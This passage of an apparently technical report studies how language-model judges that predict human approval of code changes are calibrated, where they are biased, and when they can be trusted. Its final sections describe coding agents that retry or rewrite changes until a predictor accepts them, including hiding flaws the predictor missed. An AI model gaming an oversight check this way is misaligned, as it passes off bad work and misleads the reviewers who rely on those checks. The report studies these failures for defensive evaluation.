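Recalibration adjusts a predictor's probabilities using a set of items with known human verdicts. The most common method, temperature scaling, converts each probability to log-odds, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), divides by a number *T* and converts back. With *T* = 2, a probability of 0.99 becomes 0.91 and 0.69 becomes 0.60. The items stay in the same order, so recalibration can't help a team find more bad changes with the same number of human reviews.

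Calibration can make a judge's predicted probabilities more accurate. In *Judging with Confidence*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) had language-model judges predict the share of people who would prefer one answer to another. Temperature scaling cut the mean squared error of Gemma-2-9B's token probabilities from 0.116 to 0.084, and the best form of further training reached 0.076. Training also raised agreement with the majority verdict from 81% to 87%, while temperature scaling left it at 81%. However, the test used Gemini 2.5 Flash answering as various personas in place of people, so results with human reviewers might differ.

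A correction fitted to one kind of work may not suit another. Afrin and Shihab fitted corrections for eight small judges on one type of task, such as mathematics, and applied them to another, such as summarising. Temperature scaling worsened the Brier score in 13% of these transfers. Platt scaling, which also shifts all the log-odds by a constant, worsened it in 34%. When they fitted the corrections to 16 labelled items from the new task instead, these figures fell to 9% and 12%. Each result rests on only 24 test items, and the labels came from automatic rules, but using labels from the new task also gave better results with answers from a second model.

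Even local fitting can make probabilities worse. Li, Miao and colleagues fitted a separate temperature for JEV on each of three benchmarks. On new items from the same benchmarks, the fitted temperatures improved the probabilities for one benchmark and worsened them for the other two. The researchers attribute this to the small fitting sets.

The team must also choose its acceptance threshold again after recalibration. In one of Afrin and Shihab's tests, Platt scaling moved so many scores below a fixed threshold of 0.5 that the share of items decided automatically fell from 74% to 37%, and the expected cost of the decisions rose.

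### Referral with Predictor B

Referral means sending an item to a human reviewer when the predictor isn't confident enough, much as Drexler wanted systems to seek human advice where approval was uncertain. With a threshold between 0.69 and 0.99, Predictor B accepts 700 changes automatically and refers 300. About 7 of the 700 are false approvals, an accepted-output error rate of 1%. Predictor A, which made every decision without referral, made 60 false approvals, an error rate of 6.4%.

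Referral can't catch mistakes that a predictor makes with high confidence. The 7 false approvals have the same score as the 693 good changes. Passing confident verdicts to a stronger model may not help either. In Li, Miao and colleagues' tests, JEV gave 2,332 verdicts with 100% confidence, and 97.8% of them matched the benchmark labels. GPT-6 Astra was marked right or wrong on the same items as JEV, with two exceptions, though some of the labels were faulty.

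The share of cases referred also depends on the tasks. Li, Miao and colleagues had JEV refer its uncertain verdicts to GPT-6 Astra. It referred 25% of pairs from RewardBench and 65% from the harder JudgeBench. On two new sets of tasks, the combined system had to refer 74% of the pairs to match GPT-6 Astra's accuracy.

### Choosing a threshold with a guarantee

A team could accept everything with a stated confidence of at least 90% and hope for 90% agreement, but that relies on the predictor being calibrated. It could instead label some items and pick the lowest threshold at which observed agreement reaches 90%. That threshold may have passed by luck. Jung and colleagues' method allows for this by testing thresholds as follows:

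1. Choose the highest acceptable rate of disagreement with people, α, and the acceptable chance that the method will miss this target, δ.
2. Collect a calibration set, which is a sample of items with human verdicts. If several people judged an item, use the majority verdict.
3. Start with a very strict threshold, such as 0.999. Count the items that meet it and how many of the model's verdicts on them differ from the human ones.
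4. Calculate the highest true disagreement rate that is still compatible with this count, using the binomial distribution and a confidence level of 1 − δ.
5. If this upper bound is no higher than α, lower the threshold and repeat. Stop when the bound exceeds α, and use the last threshold that passed.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the model will then agree with people on at least a fraction 1 − α of the future items it decides. The confidence scores don't have to be calibrated, because the guarantee comes from counting disagreements. Poor scores only reduce the number of items the model can decide.

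For example, suppose a team labels 500 changes, and Predictor B gives 350 of them a score of 0.99. Reviewers reject 4 of the 350, or 1.1%. With δ = 0.1, the upper bound is about 2.3%. Lowering the threshold to 0.69 would include all 500 changes, with 50 disagreements and an upper bound of about 12%. If the team tolerates 5% disagreement, it can automate only the changes scored 0.99. If it tolerates 1%, it can't automate anything yet, even though Predictor B's true error rate on those changes is exactly 1%. To support a 1% limit, the team would need at least 230 changes scored 0.99 with no rejections.

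Jung and colleagues tested the method with 500 human labels and δ = 0.1, repeating each experiment with 1,000 random splits of the data. Mistral 7B judged each item first, and the item went to GPT-3.5 and then GPT-4 only if the previous model wasn't confident enough. The simpler methods in the table used GPT-4 alone.

| | Runs that met 90% agreement on summaries | Summaries judged | Runs that met 85% agreement on chat | Chat items judged |
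|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Confidence taken at face value** | 42.0% | 89.6% | 0.1% | 95.2% |
| **Observed agreement only** | 47.5% | 57.7% | 54.4% | 60.9% |
| **Trust or Escalate** | 90.8% | 55.7% | 91.0% | 63.2% |

The models left about 44% of the summaries and 37% of the chat items undecided, which a review pipeline would send to people. *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* (2026) trained a model to produce confidence scores, and these met the agreement target more often than the earlier scores did on all four of its datasets.

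The guarantee assumes that the calibration items and future items are independent draws from the same distribution. Jung and colleagues tested a mild violation of this assumption by calibrating on answers from one group of chatbots and judging answers from another. The method still met its target in over 90% of runs, but both sets of answers came from the same chat dataset. The distribution in a development pipeline could shift more, for instance if a team adopts a new coding agent, reviewers become more lenient, or the pipeline resubmits rejected changes until one passes.

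For approval predictors, overall agreement is also the wrong quantity to guarantee. In the running example, a team could meet a target of 85% agreement by accepting every change. The team should instead apply the method only to acceptances, which limits the accepted-output error rate. That limit applies to the average over all accepted changes, so the error rate on database changes could still be much higher.

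*SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) offers a less strict guarantee that lets a model decide more items. Its method accepts a threshold if the number of errors minus α (the error limit) times the number of accepted items is −1 or less. Predictor B made 4 errors in 350 confident changes, so with a limit of 2% the result is 4 − 0.02 × 350 = −3, and the threshold passes. It would fail under Jung and colleagues' method because the upper bound on the error rate, 2.3%, is above the limit.

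However, SCOPE limits the error rate only on average over calibration sets, so the error rate at a particular team's threshold may exceed the limit. In Badshah and colleagues' experiments with a 10% limit, the error rate averaged 9.7% to 9.9%, which suggests many individual runs were above 10%. A team that will calibrate once and then merge code for months has good reason to prefer Jung and colleagues' stricter version.

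### Uncertainty that a reviewer can resolve

A score of 0.69 can mean that Predictor B can't distinguish the changes reviewers would accept from those they would reject, or that the reviewers themselves disagree. If every reviewer would accept the same 207 of the 300 referred changes and reject the other 93, any one of them could settle each case. But if 69% of reviewers would accept each change, the result depends on which reviewer gets it, and a second reviewer would contradict the first about 43% of the time.

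Models tend to have low confidence on items where people disagree. In Jung and colleagues' chat data, an average of 81.5% of annotators agreed with the majority on items the models left undecided, compared with 90.2% on items the models judged.

Lail's method tries to separate the uncertainty that more labels would reduce from real disagreement among people, so that experts label only the items where their answers would improve the judge. He tested it on 3,113 sentence pairs, each labelled by 100 people. With a budget to label 10% of the pairs, choosing them by estimated reducible uncertainty removed 83% more error from the judge's predictions than choosing them by total uncertainty. Choosing the pairs with the fewest existing labels did nearly as well, so the more elaborate method has not yet shown a clear advantage on real data. A team can make a rougher check by sending some of the 300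 changes to two reviewers separately. If the two nearly always agree, the uncertainty comes from the predictor, and one reviewer per change is enough.

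## Length, position and other biases of language-model judges

Predictor B was calibrated overall but wrong about database changes. Overall figures can also hide biases toward features that have little to do with the work itself. For example, a judge may favour changes with long descriptions, or the answer it reads first.

Researchers use "bias" for two different faults. A judge may depart from quality, for instance by preferring the longer of two answers with the same content. It may also depart from human reviewers, by preferring longer answers more than they do. A judge can have one fault without the other when reviewers themselves favour long answers. An approval predictor is supposed to predict what reviewers would accept, tastes included, so for this purpose the fault is the excess over the human preference. A team can measure it by adding a feature to a set of changes and having both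 the predictor and the reviewers judge the changes with and without it:

bias = change in the predictor's approval rate − change in the reviewers' approval rate

Suppose padding the descriptions of 100 changes lowers the reviewers' acceptances from 90 to 86 and the predictor's from 92 to 77. The bias is the predictor's shift minus the reviewers' shift, or −15 − (−4) = −11 percentage points. A predictor that ignored the padding would have a bias of +4 points.

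### The same agreement with a different winner

Suppose two coding agents, X and Y, each wrote 500 of the 1,000 changes in the running example. Reviewers would accept 455 of X's and 445 of Y's. Predictor A makes its usual 60 false approvals and 20 false rejections. In one version, these errors are split evenly between the two agents. In the other, Predictor A is biased towards long descriptions, which Y tends to write.

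| | Reviewers accept | Predictor A accepts, errors spread evenly | Predictor A accepts, favouring long descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent X** | 455 | 455 + 30 − 10 = 475 | 455 + 20 − 15 = 460 |
| **Agent Y** | 445 | 445 + 30 − 10 = 465 | 445 + 40 − 5 = 480 |

Predictor A accepts 940 changes with or without the bias, and its agreement with reviewers (92%), kappa (0.46) and accepted-output error rate (6.4%) also stay the same. But the bias turns X's lead of 10 changes into a lead of 20 for Y.

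Gaps between models on real leaderboards can be at least this small. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) examined a snapshot of AlpacaEval 2.0, which ranks chat models by win rate, and found a median gap of 1.09 percentage points between neighbours in the top ten.

### Position

Lianmin Zheng and colleagues, who introduced MT-Bench in 2023, reported that language-model judges agreed closely with people but were biased by an answer's position and length, and towards their own output. Researchers isolate position bias by showing a judge the same two answers in both orders. Presumably no team wants the order to determine the verdict, so a verdict that depends on it departs from both quality and the reviewers' standard.

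Some verdicts also change when a judge simply receives the same prompt again. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, therefore subtract those. They sent each original prompt twice and each altered prompt once, and call the difference the excess:

excess = share of verdicts that the alteration changes − share that a repetition changes

If an alteration changes 26 verdicts in 100 and a repetition changes 10, the excess is 16. This slightly understates the effect, because chance sometimes flips a changed verdict back. Lukassen and colleagues call an effect a bias only if its whole 95% confidence interval lies above 5 verdicts in 100.

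They ran tests from CALM, a benchmark of judge biases, on seven language-model judges and eight typed decision models. A typed decision model returns a probability for each allowed answer in a single pass, without writing any text. JEV, whose confidence figures appeared in the previous section, is one. Most of the others are language models fine-tuned to return probabilities. The table gives the excess per 100 verdicts.

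| Alteration | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o | Five language-model judges of 2026 | Eight typed decision models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Swap the two answers** | 37 | 21 | 1 to 6 | 8 to 24 |
| **Pad the worse answer** | 16 | 2 | 0 to 3 | 0 to 10 |
| **Pad the better answer** | 7 | 4 | 10 to 19 | 2 to 14 |
| **Add a fake citation to the worse answer** | 13 | 12 | 9 to 32 | 8 to 18 |
| **Add a fake citation to the better answer** | 7 | 14 | 26 to 35 | 8 to 38 |
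| **Rewrite either answer in an emotional tone** | 17 | 30 | 29 to 38 | 24 to 39 |
| **Claim that most people prefer the worse answer** | 15 | 3 | 1 to 6 | 3 to 27 |

Position bias has nearly disappeared in the 2026 judges (GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3.8-27B). None of them meets the criterion for a bias, although the intervals reach 9 for Haiku and 10 for Qwen. All eight typed decision models meet the criterion, despite an instruction in the prompt to ignore the order.

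That contrast is less sharp when we compare only how many verdicts changed after the swap. Clef, a typed decision model built on Qwen3.8-27B, changed 13.9% of its verdicts, and Qwen changed 14.8%. Clef has the larger excess because it never changed a verdict on repetition, while Qwen changed about 9%, so most of Qwen's changes after the swap could be noise.

### Why studies of position disagree

In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) tested five judges from 2024 and 2025 and also found almost no position bias. The share of verdicts for the first answer minus the share for the second never exceeded 0.04. Awuni and colleagues found much more position bias in four older families of open-weight models (models anyone can download). These judges picked a different winner on 55.4% of pairs when the two answers swapped places.

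The studies differ in their tests as well as their models. GPT-4o had almost no position bias in Soumik's study, while Lukassen and colleagues found an excess of 21 for the same model. Soumik showed the judges two identical answers and let them declare a tie, which is the obviously correct verdict. Lukassen and colleagues used answers that differed and allowed no ties. A judge that chooses by order when it can't tell which of two different answers is better could still pass Soumik's test easily.

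Position bias also depends on how close the two answers are in quality. Reversing their order changed 46% of the verdicts that JEV gave with less than 60% confidence, but only 3 of the 1,293 it gave with at least 90% confidence. A test with many close pairs will therefore show more position bias in the same judge. The pairs that Awuni and colleagues used were probably close, since two human annotators agreed on only 66.5% of those they labelled.

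Close pairs alone can't explain a reversal rate of 55.4%, however. Suppose a judge ignores the order but is unsure, and picks a given answer with probability *p* each time. It picks different winners in the two orders with probability

2*p*(1 − *p*)

When the order of each pair is swapped, a judge unaffected by order reverses its verdict on no more than 50% of pairs. The Gemma 2 judge reversed on 78.8%, so the order must have influenced its verdicts.

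### Length and formatting

To test for verbosity bias, researchers ask a judge to compare an answer with a longer version that adds no content. An unbiased judge should call it a tie. Soumik tested 50 answers this way, with longer versions about 2.8 times the original length. His bias score is the share of verdicts for the longer version minus the share for the shorter one.

| Judge | Preference for the longer version |
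|---|---|
| **Claude Sonnet 4** | −0.12 |
| **GPT-4o** | −0.04 |
| **Gemini 2.5 Flash** | +0.24 |
| **Gemini 2.5 Pro** | +0.40 |
| **Llama 3.3 70B** | +0.44 |

As a check, he also cut 25 answers short so that the longer version of each was more complete. Each of the five judges chose the complete version at least 88% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4's slight preference for brevity therefore seems to come from penalizing filler.

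Judges' bias against padding is now stronger. All five 2026 judges in Lukassen and colleagues' study showed it, and their median accuracy fell from 97% to 85% when the better answer was padded. Padding the worse answer hardly changed their accuracy. GPT-3.5 Turbo rewarded padding, so its accuracy rose from 86% to 95% when the better answer was padded and fell to 72% when the worse one was.

The 2026 judges look unbiased on the original CALM benchmark, which pads only the worse answer. A judge that favors a feature is led to the wrong choice only when the worse answer has that feature, and a judge that penalizes it only when the better answer does. A test should therefore add the feature to each answer in turn.

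Soumik's test can also detect weaker preferences, because his two answers have the same content and even a slight preference for length can decide which one a judge picks. In Lukassen and colleagues' pairs, the judges chose the better answer 97% of the time, and a slight preference for length would rarely change their choice. GPT-4o, however, is close to neutral in both studies.

Neither length test included people, so neither shows whether the judges differed from human reviewers. Many reviewers also dislike padding. If they penalize it as heavily as the 2026 judges do, the penalty is not a flaw in predicting approval.

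Soumik compared judges with people on formatting, using pairs of texts with the same content, one in plain prose and the other in markdown, a simple notation for headings, lists and bold text. Four of the five judges strongly preferred markdown, with scores from +0.40 to +0.76, while GPT-4o scored only +0.10. On 30 of the pairs, two people chose markdown 57% of the time on average, while those four judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time, a gap of 17 to 40 percentage points. With only 30 pairs, the smallest gap could be due to chance, but the largest is unlikely to be. A team whose coding agent writes its descriptions in tidy markdown should run this comparison with its own reviewers.

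### A judge's own work and its family's

A strong model may often choose its own answer because that answer is better. A test for self-preference therefore has to hold quality constant. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, did it as follows:

1. Twenty models each answered 100 questions.
2. Two other models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored every answer from 0 to 10. Answers to the same question within 0.25 points of each other counted as equal in quality.
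3. Each of the twenty models compared its own answer with equally good answers from others, in both orders. A choice counted only if the model chose its own answer both times.
4. Each model also compared equally good answers by two other models, one of which served as the target. The share of pairs in which it chose the target both times was the baseline.

Self-preference is the rate in step 3 minus the baseline. For LongCat-Flash-Chat it is 0.741 − 0.434 = 0.307, the highest of the twenty models. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 it is 0.193 − 0.422 = −0.229, so that model tended to choose other models' answers over its own. The bias was statistically significant in 17 of the 20 models, with about half favouring their own answers and half favouring others'. Even among the thirteen models that could reliably recognise a much better answer, only three were close to neutral about their own answers.

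Yang and colleagues intend the baseline to remove general tastes, such as a liking for a certain style, but it seems to remove less than that. Each answer in a pair from other models takes a turn as the target, so the baseline is about half the rate at which a judge's verdict stays the same when the two answers swap places. This corrects for order effects, but if a judge likes a style that its own answers happen to have, that preference still counts as self-preference. The scores also depend on two models' judgments of which answers are equal in quality. Three human experts grouped some of the answers by quality, and their groupings matched the models' on 79.8% of a deliberately hard sample.

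A judge can favour answers from other models in its own family, as well as its own answers. Awuni and colleagues tested for this family preference with 194 prompts, six pairings of four model families, both answer orders and four judges, for a total of 9,312 judgments.

Awuni and colleagues measured each judge's bias toward its own model family by comparing its support for that family's answers with the other three judges' support for the same family. The Qwen judge gave Qwen's answers 62.0% support, while the other judges gave them 54.4%, a difference of 7.6 points. The difference was also 7.6 points for Yi (49.7% against 42.1%), 8.4 for Gemma and 3.4 for Llama. Comparing a judge's support for its own family with its support for the other families would mix bias with answer quality. By that measure the Qwen judge looks strongly biased, at 16 points, and the Yi judge unbiased, but Qwen's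 answers were the strongest in the set and Yi's the weakest.

Human verdicts on the same answers did not explain the lift, although the two annotators' labels were noisy (kappa 0.48). Familiarity may explain part of it. Text from a judge's own model family was about twice as predictable to that judge, token by token, and controlling for this reduced the measured effect by 61%. In a pipeline where one developer's models both write and review the code, a lift of this size could easily exceed the real difference between two coding agents.

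### Citations, tone and claimed majorities

Researchers test for other biases by adding a cue that should not affect the judgment. For authority bias, Lukassen and colleagues added an invented book reference, web address or quotation to one of the answers. Judges in the earlier CALM study had trusted such citations, but of the judges in the table above, only GPT-3.5 Turbo still did. The median accuracy of the 2026 judges was 67% without the citation, 89% with it on the worse answer and 31% with it on the better one. If a benchmark added citations only to the worse answers, citations would appear to make judges more accurate.

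The judges may be right to distrust made-up sources, and some of these were implausible. Lukassen and colleagues say that only a test with real citations could settle whether the judges are wrong to disfavor them.

In the test for sentiment bias, a model rewrote one answer in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone but kept its conclusion. Rewriting the better answer this way lowered the median accuracy of the 2026 judges from 97% to 30%, and that of the typed decision models from 99% to 42%. An angry tone changed 80% of the 2026 judges' verdicts, and a cheerful tone changed 44%.

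This is the largest effect in the study and perhaps the hardest to call a bias. The two answers in each pair were both correct and differed mainly in clarity, which an emotional rewrite also affects. One of the angry rewrites opens with "Seriously? Do I have to spell it out for you?", which many human reviewers would also mark down.

Being swayed by claimed majorities is a clearer fault. Adding a sentence that said 60% to 90% of people preferred the worse answer changed up to 27 verdicts per 100 in typed decision models. Five of the eight typed decision models counted as biased, while none of the 2026 language-model judges did. Clef and Perplexity Decider, two of the most susceptible, are built on Qwen3.8-27B, which changed only 6 verdicts per 100. The extra bias seems to come from the conversion to a typed decision model, or from the way such a model receives and answers questions. Review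 systems that show their predictor earlier votes or comments should be tested for this bias.

Notes that gave an assistant's identity, such as "Black" or "Female", changed no more verdicts than a neutral note that called it a software engineer. Any added note changes a few verdicts, and without the neutral note for comparison, those changes would have looked like prejudice. The test provides little evidence about subtler signs of identity, such as names or dialect.

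Referring uncertain cases to people, as described in the previous section, helps with some of these biases. Across most tests, the cue changed 30% of the verdicts that the typed decision models gave with less than 60% confidence and 3% of those they gave with more than 90%. Referral would therefore catch many of the verdicts that a swap or a claimed majority could change. But an emotional tone or a citation on the better answer changed even confident verdicts.

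All of these tests compare two answers. A predictor that accepts or rejects one change at a time has no answer order to swap, but its verdicts may still depend on length, tone and similar features. These effects could be quite different in size from those in paired comparisons.

### Judges that also see images

Some reviewers approve work with a visual part, such as a web page change accompanied by a screenshot. *MM-JudgeBias* (Lee, Park and Im, 2026) tested 26 models that accept images by having them score answers to questions about pictures, then removing or replacing part of the input, which should lower the score. It measured the reduction as a share of the largest possible reduction.

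| What the judge received | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A black image** | 91% | 68% | 19% |
| **A black image and no question** | 99% | 92% | 20% |
| **An unrelated image** | 96% | 96% | 30% |
| **An unrelated question** | 98% | 99% | 100% |

GPT-5.1 reacted fully to an answer that didn't match the question. But it kept most of its score when it was given neither the question nor the picture, so it must have relied largely on how the answer read. These models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better. A team can run the same check by withholding the screenshots for a few changes and seeing whether its predictor still accepts those changes.

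### Remedies and their costs

Telling a judge to be impartial is the simplest remedy, but it is not enough. Lukassen and colleagues prompted the judge to disregard the order and length of the answers, yet the typed decision models still showed position bias and the 2026 judges still penalized padding.

In order averaging, the team gives the judge the same question twice, with the answers in opposite orders. If the judge gives probabilities, the team averages the two probabilities for each answer. This removes position bias by construction, because each answer has been in each position once. For the typed decision models, order averaging changed accuracy by between −0.2 and +3.8 percentage points and doubled the cost. The doubling matters little at their prices, since a typical 2026 language-model judge costs 37 times as much.

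If the judge gives only verdicts, the usual rule is to keep a verdict that stays the same when the answers are swapped and otherwise declare a tie. Soumik tried this on 400 MT-Bench comparisons. It raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's agreement with people by 4.7 points, but the gain was no longer significant after he corrected for the number of tests. Flash had almost no position bias by his measure, so the gain may have come from the extra ties, since a tie counts as correct when people also called one. Ties also discard whatever the judges noticed about the quality of the answers, and in Awuni and colleagues' experiment more than half of the pairs became ties.

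Soumik got larger gains by combining the swap with a request for scores on five criteria and step-by-step reasoning, which raised agreement by 11.5 points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 7.5 for Flash. The reasoning alone, in a single call, raised Claude's agreement by 7.3 points. Flash had the highest agreement of any judge he tested, 71.0%, at about a tenth of a cent per comparison. Claude reached 69.5% at about fifteen times the price. The gains for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro were small enough to be due to chance.

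Breaking the verdict into parts can also reduce self-preference. Yang and colleagues had judges choose the better answer separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, then took the majority of the five choices. This cut the bias by an average of 31.5% in four models that strongly favoured their own answers. The bias in LongCat-Flash-Chat fell by 69.9%, so the other three improved much less. The method costs more to run, and much of the bias remained. Asking the judges to explain their reasoning first sometimes slightly increased the bias.

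Length control, a statistical correction that Yann Dubois and colleagues introduced for AlpacaEval in 2024, estimates what a system's win rate would be if its answers were as long as its opponent's. It needs no further judgments, but it removes the whole effect of length, including any preference that reviewers share, so it could overcorrect an approval predictor. A team would do better to estimate how length affects both the predictor's verdicts and the reviewers', and remove only the difference. Length control also doesn't help with other biases. When Awuni and colleagues allowed for length, quality and several other factors, family preference was no smaller.

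Mixed panels, which combine judges from different families, reduce family preference but don't remove it, and they require one call for each judge. On a panel with one judge from each of the four families, each family's answers get a quarter of the lift their own judge would give them alone. That is 0.9 to 2.1 points by Awuni and colleagues' figures, so the advantage of one family over another shrinks to about a point. The balance matters because other combinations of judges changed the outcome of 18.5% of the comparisons. Work by people, or by a model from a fifth family, would get no lift.

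A panel of judges helps less with biases that its members share. In Lukassen and colleagues' study, when an emotional rewrite changed one 2026 judge's verdict, it also changed another's 81% of the time, compared with 10% when the first judge's verdict stayed the same. Most members of a panel would therefore change their verdicts on the same pairs, and only human verdicts on the rewritten answers could show whether those changes were correct.

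## Agreement on outputs chosen to win approval

In the bias tests in the previous section, researchers deliberately padded answers or changed their tone. A coding agent's output can gradually change in the same ways if the pipeline keeps whichever version the predictor accepts. An agreement rate applies only to the kind of sample the team measured it on. Once the predictor filters the pipeline's output, picks among several attempts or supplies the reward for training the agent, the accepted changes may differ from that sample in the features that mislead the predictor.

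### The arithmetic of retries

Predictor A accepts 60 of the 100 changes that reviewers would reject, so a bad change has a 60% chance of getting through. Suppose the agent may submit three attempts at a task, all three are bad, and the predictor's verdicts are independent. The chance that it rejects all three is 0.4³ = 0.064, so at least one gets through 93.6% of the time. The table also includes the stricter predictor from the section on agreement rates, which accepts 20% of bad changes.

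| Bad attempts allowed | Predictor A accepts at least one | Stricter predictor accepts at least one |
|---|---|---|
| **1** | 60% | 20% |
| **3** | 93.6% | 48.8% |
| **10** | 99.99% | 89.3% |

Suppose the agent always succeeds on 900 tasks and always fails on the other 100. With three attempts per task, Predictor A accepts nearly all of the 900 good changes and about 94 bad ones. The error rate among accepted outputs rises from 6.4% to 9.4%, close to the 10% the team would get without a predictor, even though Predictor A judges each submission as well as it did before.

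Real attempts are seldom independent. If all three contain the same flaw and the predictor treats that flaw the same way each time, the figure stays at 60%. If the agent learns why the predictor rejected its first attempt, it may find a version that hides the flaw, and the figure could exceed 93.6%. The 60% may also be too low for a newer, stronger agent than the one it was measured on. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) reports that stronger generators produce wrong outputs that pass fixed checks more often.

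Retries do help when the agent sometimes succeeds, but only up to a point. If half of its attempts at a task are good and it keeps trying until Predictor A accepts one, the accepted change is bad with probability

0.6 / (0.6 + 0.978) ≈ 38%

Allowing more attempts doesn't lower this figure. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, describe the same cap for programs that a model rewrites until they pass unit tests. They found that the best number of attempts was often below 10, because wrong programs that pass the tests do harm.

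### More rounds and lower thresholds

Cho and Sun (2026), in *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows*, study a workflow in which one model writes an answer and a second scores it from 0 to 1. The first model revises the answer until the score reaches a threshold or the rounds run out. The workflow releases the first answer that reaches the threshold and sends the remaining tasks to a human expert. Lowering the threshold or allowing more rounds can only raise the share of tasks automated or leave it unchanged. The error rate among released answers can go either way. When the team allows one more round,

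change in error rate = (new releases / all releases) × (error rate of new releases − old error rate)

In their toy case, three equally common tasks pass in rounds one, two and three respectively, and only the second-round answer is wrong. The error rate among released answers is 0 after one round, 1/2 after two and 1/3 after three. Changing the threshold can affect the error rate just as irregularly, because it can change which answer the workflow releases for a task. In the same case with three rounds, raising the threshold once increases the error rate from 1/3 to 2/3, and raising it again reduces the rate to 0, although the workflow releases an answer to every task at all three thresholds.

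Cho and Sun also ran ten rounds on questions about financial reports. GPT-5.4 mini wrote the answers, and GPT-6 Luna scored them. The table covers 1,476 difficult questions.

| Threshold and rounds | Tasks automated | Error rate among released answers |
|---|---|---|
| **0.90, one round** | 31.7% | 13.5% |
| **0.90, two rounds** | 62.9% | 14.4% |
| **1.00, one round** | 2.2% | 6.3% |
| **1.00, ten rounds** | 18.3% | 1.5% |

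The second round nearly doubled automation at the lower threshold, but about 15.4% of the answers it added were wrong, which raised the overall error rate. More rounds seem to have helped at the strictest threshold, though the counts are small, with 2 errors in 32 releases after one round and 4 in 270 after ten. The labels came from a benchmark's automatic grader, which the researchers corrected with AI help, so no working experts judged these answers.

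Requiring repeated high scores did not safely replace human labels. On a broader set of questions, a rule that released an answer only after five consecutive scores of at least 0.95 still had an error rate of 5.7%, above the 5% limit that Cho and Sun set.

A rising acceptance rate is no proof of improvement either. Wu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?*, model loops in which a repair can break a valid answer as well as fix an invalid one. If a share *Q* of changes is good,

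acceptance rate = *Q* × (share of good changes accepted) + (1 − *Q*) × (share of bad changes accepted)

In the running example, 90% of changes are good and Predictor A accepts 94% of all changes. Suppose repeated repairs lower the good share to 85% and make the bad changes more convincing, so that Predictor A accepts 80% of them. If it still accepts 97.8% of good changes, its overall acceptance rate rises to 0.85 × 0.978 + 0.15 × 0.8 = 95.1%, even though quality has fallen. A repair can break a valid answer, and in the worst of Wu and colleagues' measurements, the chance of this was close to 94%.

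### Agreement on papers but not on rewrites

Choosing among versions of one item differs from ranking separate items. *Ranking Agreement Does Not Reveal Paragraph-Edit Agreement* (Yang and Wang, 2026) tests whether two scorers that rank papers alike also agree about which revisions help. The motivating case is an author who uses a fast classifier to choose revisions because consulting the real evaluator repeatedly is impractical.

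Their classifier was a logistic regression on word frequencies and counts of features such as figures, equations and headings. They trained it on accept and reject decisions for 21,141 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference. The evaluators were two publicly released acceptance predictors fine-tuned from the same small language model, one on ICLR papers and the other on papers associated with several venues.

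On 1,667 ICLR papers, the classifier's ranking had a correlation of 0.73 with the ICLR predictor's. Given one accepted and one rejected paper, the classifier scored the accepted one higher 70% of the time and the ICLR predictor did so 72% of the time. On this evidence the classifier looks like a reasonable stand-in. Yang and Wang then compared the scorers on revisions:

1. They selected 200 papers from 2026 and had GPT-6 Luna write up to 24 versions of each, with one paragraph rewritten to read more convincingly to reviewers. The instructions ruled out any change to the facts, the numbers or the strength of the claims.
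2. A rule-based check protected numbers, equations and citations, and GPT-6.1 Sol judged whether the meaning had stayed the same. About 70% of the rewrites passed. The main comparison used 3,321 versions of 198 papers.
3. Each scorer rated the original paper and every version of it.
4. Within each paper, Yang and Wang ranked the versions by how much each scorer's rating had changed. They calculated the correlation between two scorers' rankings and averaged it over the papers.

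| Scorers compared, on the same 198 papers | Correlation on original papers | Average correlation on rewrites |
|---|---|---|
| **Classifier and ICLR predictor** | 0.72 | −0.01 |
| **Classifier and multi-venue predictor** | 0.48 | −0.02 |
| **The two predictors** | 0.60 | 0.05 |

The 95% confidence interval for the first figure on rewrites runs from −0.05 to 0.03, so any agreement on average is likely small. Even the two predictors, which share a base model, barely agreed with each other. Using the classifier to pick one of five rewrites raised the ICLR predictor's score no more than a random pick did, while using the ICLR predictor itself raised its score by 1.8 points out of 100 more than a random pick.

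A scorer can rank papers by vocabulary, length and number of figures, but rewriting one paragraph leaves most of these features unchanged, so the scorer may have trouble choosing between two versions of the same paper. The pull-request classifier described at the start of this report might have the same trouble with two versions of one change, because it relied heavily on the length of titles and descriptions. Yang and Wang found that this can't be the whole explanation, because the classifier's word features alone produced much of its agreement with the ICLR predictor on original papers.

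The rewrites moved the predictors' scores by only 1.0 to 1.4 points on average, which weakens the result. The planned tests used low-precision arithmetic, and rounding errors obscured these changes, so Yang and Wang rescored everything at full precision. The table's figures on rewrites come from the full-precision scores, but the planned tests had also found correlations near zero. Adding a single space to a paper moved the scores about half as much as an ordinary rewrite did. For the rewrites that moved the ICLR predictor's score more than a space usually would, the estimated correlation was 0.05, with an interval from −0.07 to 0.17, so some agreement on the larger effects remains possible.

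The meaning checks were also imperfect. One researcher inspected 20 of the accepted rewrites and found them all valid, but 13 of 30 items that a second model had disputed were invalid. More importantly for approval prediction, no panel of people judged the rewrites, so the study shows that the scorers disagreed about presentation changes but not which scorer, if any, would have matched human reviewers. It covers one classifier, one writing model and two closely related predictors. Yang and Wang cite an earlier comparison with a similar pattern, in which two AI reviewers' scores correlated at 0.80 on original papers but only 0.09 to 0.42 on the gains from revising whole papers.

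### Reward-model overoptimisation

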